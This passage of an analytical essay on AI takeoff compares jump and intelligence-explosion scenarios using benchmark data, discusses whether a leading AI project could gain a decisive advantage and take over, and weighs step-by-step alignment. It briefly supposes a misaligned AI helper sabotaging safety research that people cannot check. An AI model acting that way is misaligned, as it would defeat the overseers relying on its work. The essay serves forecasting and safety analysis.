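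On three of the four measures, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

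Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted each measure well. Martin defines a discontinuity as a switch to a new growth mode, and a single exponential or hyperbola through the same points doesn't imply a switch the way two separate lines do. AI Impacts had the same problem with the *Great Eastern*, a giant Victorian steamship that was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The date of the break in AI progress is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

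The size of the initial jump is easier to estimate. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 on 12 September 2024. The previous record was 130.0, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set 0.23 years earlier. Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year, which gives

6.6/6 − 0.23 ≈ 0.9 years.

However, that trend includes models that came out after o1-mini. AI Impacts' method would use only the earlier records, from GPT-4's 126.2 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0 in June 2024. They imply a slope of 3.0 points a year, and

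6.6/3.0 − 0.23 ≈ 2.0 years.

Both figures are far below AI Impacts' ten-year cut-off. Even with the lower slope, o1-mini would have needed a score of about 161 to reach it, and no model in Epoch's data scored that high until April 2026. Its actual score was within the range expected for the next record under Epoch's older trend, so that score alone could not have shown that the trend had changed.

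A ten-year cut-off may be too strict for a field that moves this quickly. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom in 2012, doesn't meet it either. Reasoning models do count as a discontinuity under Martin's definition if the two-line description is correct. They would also fit a pattern Grace noticed in the historical data. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump.

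Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is a more recent candidate. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Companies reported a far larger number of serious flaws after its release, but they were also spending far more to find them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the code.

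On Anthropic's index of general capability, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier models, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead. Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, so its score doesn't show that the best models had returned to the trend.

Neither model comes close to a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. Opus 4.7 doesn't meet Martin's standard either, since it continued an existing trend. Mythos Preview would meet it only if it marked a lasting step up or the start of faster growth, and a single high score can't establish that. The general index shows little sign of either so far. When Claude Fable 5 set a new record on the index in June 2026, its score of 162.5 was within a point of the line that reasoning models had followed since 2024.

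## The four combinations and what each implies

The evidence so far doesn't rule out a jump, so it matters what would follow from one. In September 2021 Martin and Daniel Eth, another AI risk researcher, published *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a series that maps disagreements about AI risk as a diagram of linked questions. Two of the questions are whether there will be an intelligence explosion and whether AI capability will jump around the time of AGI. The yes or no answers to these questions give four combinations.

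### A narrower meaning of "discontinuity"

Martin and Eth define an intelligence explosion as a process in which AGI speeds up progress in AI hardware or software until the progress curve is almost vertical over a large range. It doesn't have to start the moment AGI arrives. They expect AGI to cause one through software alone if further gains in intelligence don't become harder too quickly, intelligence has no ceiling just above human level, and progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up.

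Under the 2021 definition, a discontinuity is a very large and very sudden departure from the earlier trend, excluding any acceleration that comes from AI improving itself. It can take AI up to AGI, from AGI to something far more capable, or both. In 2020 Martin had counted every switch to a new growth mode as a discontinuity, so anyone who expected self-improvement to start abruptly was also predicting one.

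Martin and Eth's example of such a cause is whole-brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. An emulation that is 99% finished presumably has far less than 99% of the abilities of a finished one. The last of a small number of major breakthroughs could also cause a jump. They think spare computing power could not cause a jump by itself, because gradually improving AI would gradually use it up, but it could make a jump from another cause much bigger.

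Read literally, the narrower definition puts the sharp and gradual paths of Martin's 2020 model in the same cell, the one for an explosion without a discontinuity. Two people can therefore give the same answers to both questions and still disagree about how abruptly the explosion will start.

### Four trajectories

Invented numbers make the four combinations easier to compare. Suppose we measure capability on a single scale where AGI scores 100, and the best AI now scores 25 and will take two years to double that score.

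- **Neither:** Capability keeps doubling every two years. It reaches AGI in year 4 and 1,600 in year 12.
- **Jump only:** Capability reaches 50 in year 2, and then a new method takes it to 1,600 within weeks. That is ten years of progress at the old rate, roughly AI Impacts' minimum for a jump. Afterwards it goes back to doubling every two years.
- **Explosion only:** Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability reaches 50 in year 2, AGI in year 3 and 1,600 about 11 months later. The formula reaches infinity in year 4.
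- **Both:** Capability reaches 50 in year 2, jumps to 1,600 within weeks, and then grows as the explosive path does from that level. The formula reaches infinity 23 days later.

| Path | From half of AGI level to AGI | From AGI to 16 times that level | Next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| Jump only | Weeks at most | Weeks at most | 2 years |
| Explosion only | 1 year | 11 months | 11 days |
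| Both | Weeks at most | Weeks at most | 11 days |

A single scale is a large simplification, as Martin and Eth acknowledge about their own model. In their example, a language model's usefulness could jump while its accuracy improves continuously. Extra computing power raises its accuracy on some test from 99% to 99.9%, exactly on trend, but the better model might be able to plan a year ahead instead of a day, and so run a company where its predecessor could only write news articles.

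### Where the main views fit

Martin and Eth summarise three people's published views, along with that of a generic sceptic, as follows.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth once AGI is mature | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant intermediate doublings | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubles every few weeks to months | Doubles over years or longer |
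| Many comparably powerful AGI systems | Yes or no: No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody in the table expects a jump without an explosion. Hanson and the sceptic share a cell even though they disagree greatly about growth. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so "no explosion" can still mean change far faster than anything in history. Hanson's "no" to a discontinuity depends on the new definition. Martin and Eth assume that, without an explosion, the economy switches to a new, faster exponential. If AI capability did the same, it would have counted as a discontinuity under Martin's 2020 definition.

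### How much warning each path gives

The path with neither a jump nor an explosion gives the most warning if progress continues at roughly today's pace, but Hanson's version of it could go from AGI to 16 times that level in four months. The June 2020 follow-up to Martin's post also suggested that if change is slow, people might get used to each improvement and not notice the danger until too late.

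If there is an intelligence explosion without a sudden jump, weaker systems come first, and people can learn from them if they know the systems exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that capability could rise rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results. How much warning people get also depends on how gradually self-improvement begins, which the grid doesn't show.

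A jump gives little or no warning beforehand, though the jump itself should alarm people. If there is no explosion, they have years to respond, as long as the first system after the jump hasn't already done irreparable damage. If there is also an explosion, they have about three weeks in the example above. In *takes on takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Leo Gao adds that catastrophe could even come before the warning incident.

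### Can one project get far enough ahead?

Martin wrote in 2020 that if we were confident of a discontinuity, we would more or less know that a superintelligent AI would appear without warning and become the single dominant power. Replying to a comment, he called this outcome "essentially guaranteed".

That is plausible if there is also an explosion. Suppose a rival is still at the old level when the leader jumps, and copies the new method six months later. By then the leader's explosion has been over for months. But on the jump-only path, the rival reaches 1,600 when the leader is only at about 1,900. The leader loses most of its 32-fold advantage unless it uses those six months to gain lasting control.

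The leading project might come to dominate the world, but the United States did not, even though it was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years. Martin and Eth (2021) make a more cautious claim, that after a discontinuity AGI probably won't be widespread *initially*, because one project will presumably get there first. Whether others catch up depends on how easy the method is to copy, how well the leader keeps its secrets, and whether it absorbs or eliminates its rivals.

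A project can also gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, without any jump. Martin's example comes from Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). In its scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the transition. Some get huge investments, or governments nationalise them and give them almost unlimited money. They keep their own discoveries secret but still benefit from everyone else's. The leader starts a year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks reduce its lead to six months. By then, six months of progress equals 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo thought it at least reasonably likely that the leader could then take over the world.

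In January 2021 Kokotajlo wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the original argument was wrong because it confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the others can produce 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader now needs 3,000 secret ideas.

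Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally, and the time gap becomes much shorter.

On the explosion-only path, if two identical projects are six months apart and learn nothing from each other or anyone else, the leader is 1.5 times as capable as its rival when it reaches AGI, and nine times as capable when its capability reaches 1,600. So the danger depends heavily on how much of the leader's progress is private. A laboratory whose own unreleased AI did most of its research would be close to this case.

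Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. It might take over a government through lobbying and activism, without fighting it. A commenter suggested that leaks and spying, which depend on people, might not speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of its lead.

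The six-month lead is still used as a planning assumption. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, models an 18-month takeoff with a follower six months behind. It takes these numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now runs, and doesn't present them as estimates. Kokotajlo's later policy roadmap, "AI 2040", which a Lawfare podcast examined in 2026, describes the United States and China being extremely open about their AI research, the opposite of companies going quiet.

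With neither a jump nor an explosion, a six-month lead makes the leader only about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every two years. If capability doubles every month, as it might on Hanson's view, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. AGI would then stay widespread only if rivals could quickly buy or copy one another's advances.

### Which alignment methods could work?

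Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to. Martin argues that any alignment method in which a weaker AI supervises a stronger one would probably fail after a jump, because a supervisor from before the jump would be too far behind to judge the system that came after it.

Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification is a method of this kind. In amplification, a person works with many copies of an existing AI, dividing a hard question among them and combining their answers, so that the team can do more than the person or any one copy could. In distillation, developers train a new model to produce the team's answers on its own. Copies of the new model then join the person for the next round. The team has to be able to recognise each new model's mistakes, so the steps from one model to the next have to be small.

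If no such steps are available, Martin thinks developers would need ambitious value learning, in which the AI works out a full account of human values from what people do and say. The developers would get only one attempt, and the account would have to be accurate enough for a superhuman system to act on without later correction.

The "one attempt" claim fits the path with both a jump and an explosion. With only a jump, supervision fails once, but the claim is too strong because people who survive the first system can start again from the new level, with years for each further step. With only an explosion, Martin thinks step-by-step supervision could work even if the whole process is very quick. If progress is both slow and continuous, he expects that AI will grow out of existing machine learning and that narrower alignment methods will be the best choice.

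Gao's main worry about jumps is the more general one that a system after a jump may work differently, so earlier alignment research may no longer apply to it, and success with earlier systems may have made people overconfident. He also notes that a smooth increase in computing power can cause a sudden change in what a system does.

Step-by-step methods need somebody to build the steps, and continuous progress doesn't guarantee that anyone will. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, assumes that general capability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily with calendar time. The plan can tolerate surprises if they are not too large, frequent or general. Its review of earlier research found only a few tasks on which a model went straight from chance to more than 90% correct. Its two examples,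 GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a test its designers had chosen to be difficult for language models, both involved roughly a tenfold increase in training computation or more.

A developer who increases computation tenfold can, in principle, go back and train the models in between. But if the final model takes 10 units of computation, models at 2, 4 and 8 units take 14 in total, more than the final model. Training a single model at about 3 units uses much less, but leaves two roughly threefold steps. Developers in a race have an obvious reason to skip both options. Martin's room for step-by-step alignment therefore exists only if developers choose to train intermediate models or somebody makes them do so.

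In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI said it had once pictured AGI as a single moment but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It concluded that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and gave its initial decision not to release GPT-2 as an example of the older view. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disputed that example, Fortune (2025) reported. He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, which was already a step-by-step approach. So a developer can be cautious with a new model without believing in jumps.

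A later case shows the approach working on a small scale. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. Because the failures were recoverable, OpenAI was able to pause access, build new tests and monitoring, and then restore limited access.

### Does clock time matter more than continuity?

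Martin concluded in 2020 that clock time matters more than whether progress is continuous. He thought continuity still mattered, because a jump implies a much quicker takeoff and because step-by-step methods would probably fail if the jump were big. A commenter disagreed, arguing that jumps determine which research agendas can work and that clock time has very little influence on them. The commenter thought clock time might matter more for strategy and policy, but guessed that even there continuity would affect what sort of institutions to aim for.

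The commenter is right that a researcher can't choose between value learning and amplification based on clock time alone. But step-by-step methods also need enough time for each step. On the explosion-only path, the last doubling before 1,600 takes 23 days. If people need two months to check each new model, they must skip steps or stop development while they catch up. *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, by an author at MIRI, similarly objects to OpenAI's reasoning on the grounds that extreme change can be predictable and still be unsafe.

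DeepMind's answer is to use AI to speed up the safety work too. Each aligned generation would help align the next, so the amount of safety work done between generations would matter more than the number of days. This depends on the AI helpers already being aligned, since a misaligned model could sabotage research that people can't easily check. The MIRI author objects that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that will reliably try to solve alignment.

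Governments probably can't speed up in the same way, so Martin's emphasis on clock time is more persuasive for them. But his reason for linking clock time to jumps fails when there is no explosion. Suppose an international agreement takes two years to negotiate. On the jump-only path, if governments start on the day of the jump, capability doubles once before they finish. On the explosion-only path, they could start earlier, when AI is at half of AGI level, and they would finish on the date when the formula reaches infinity.
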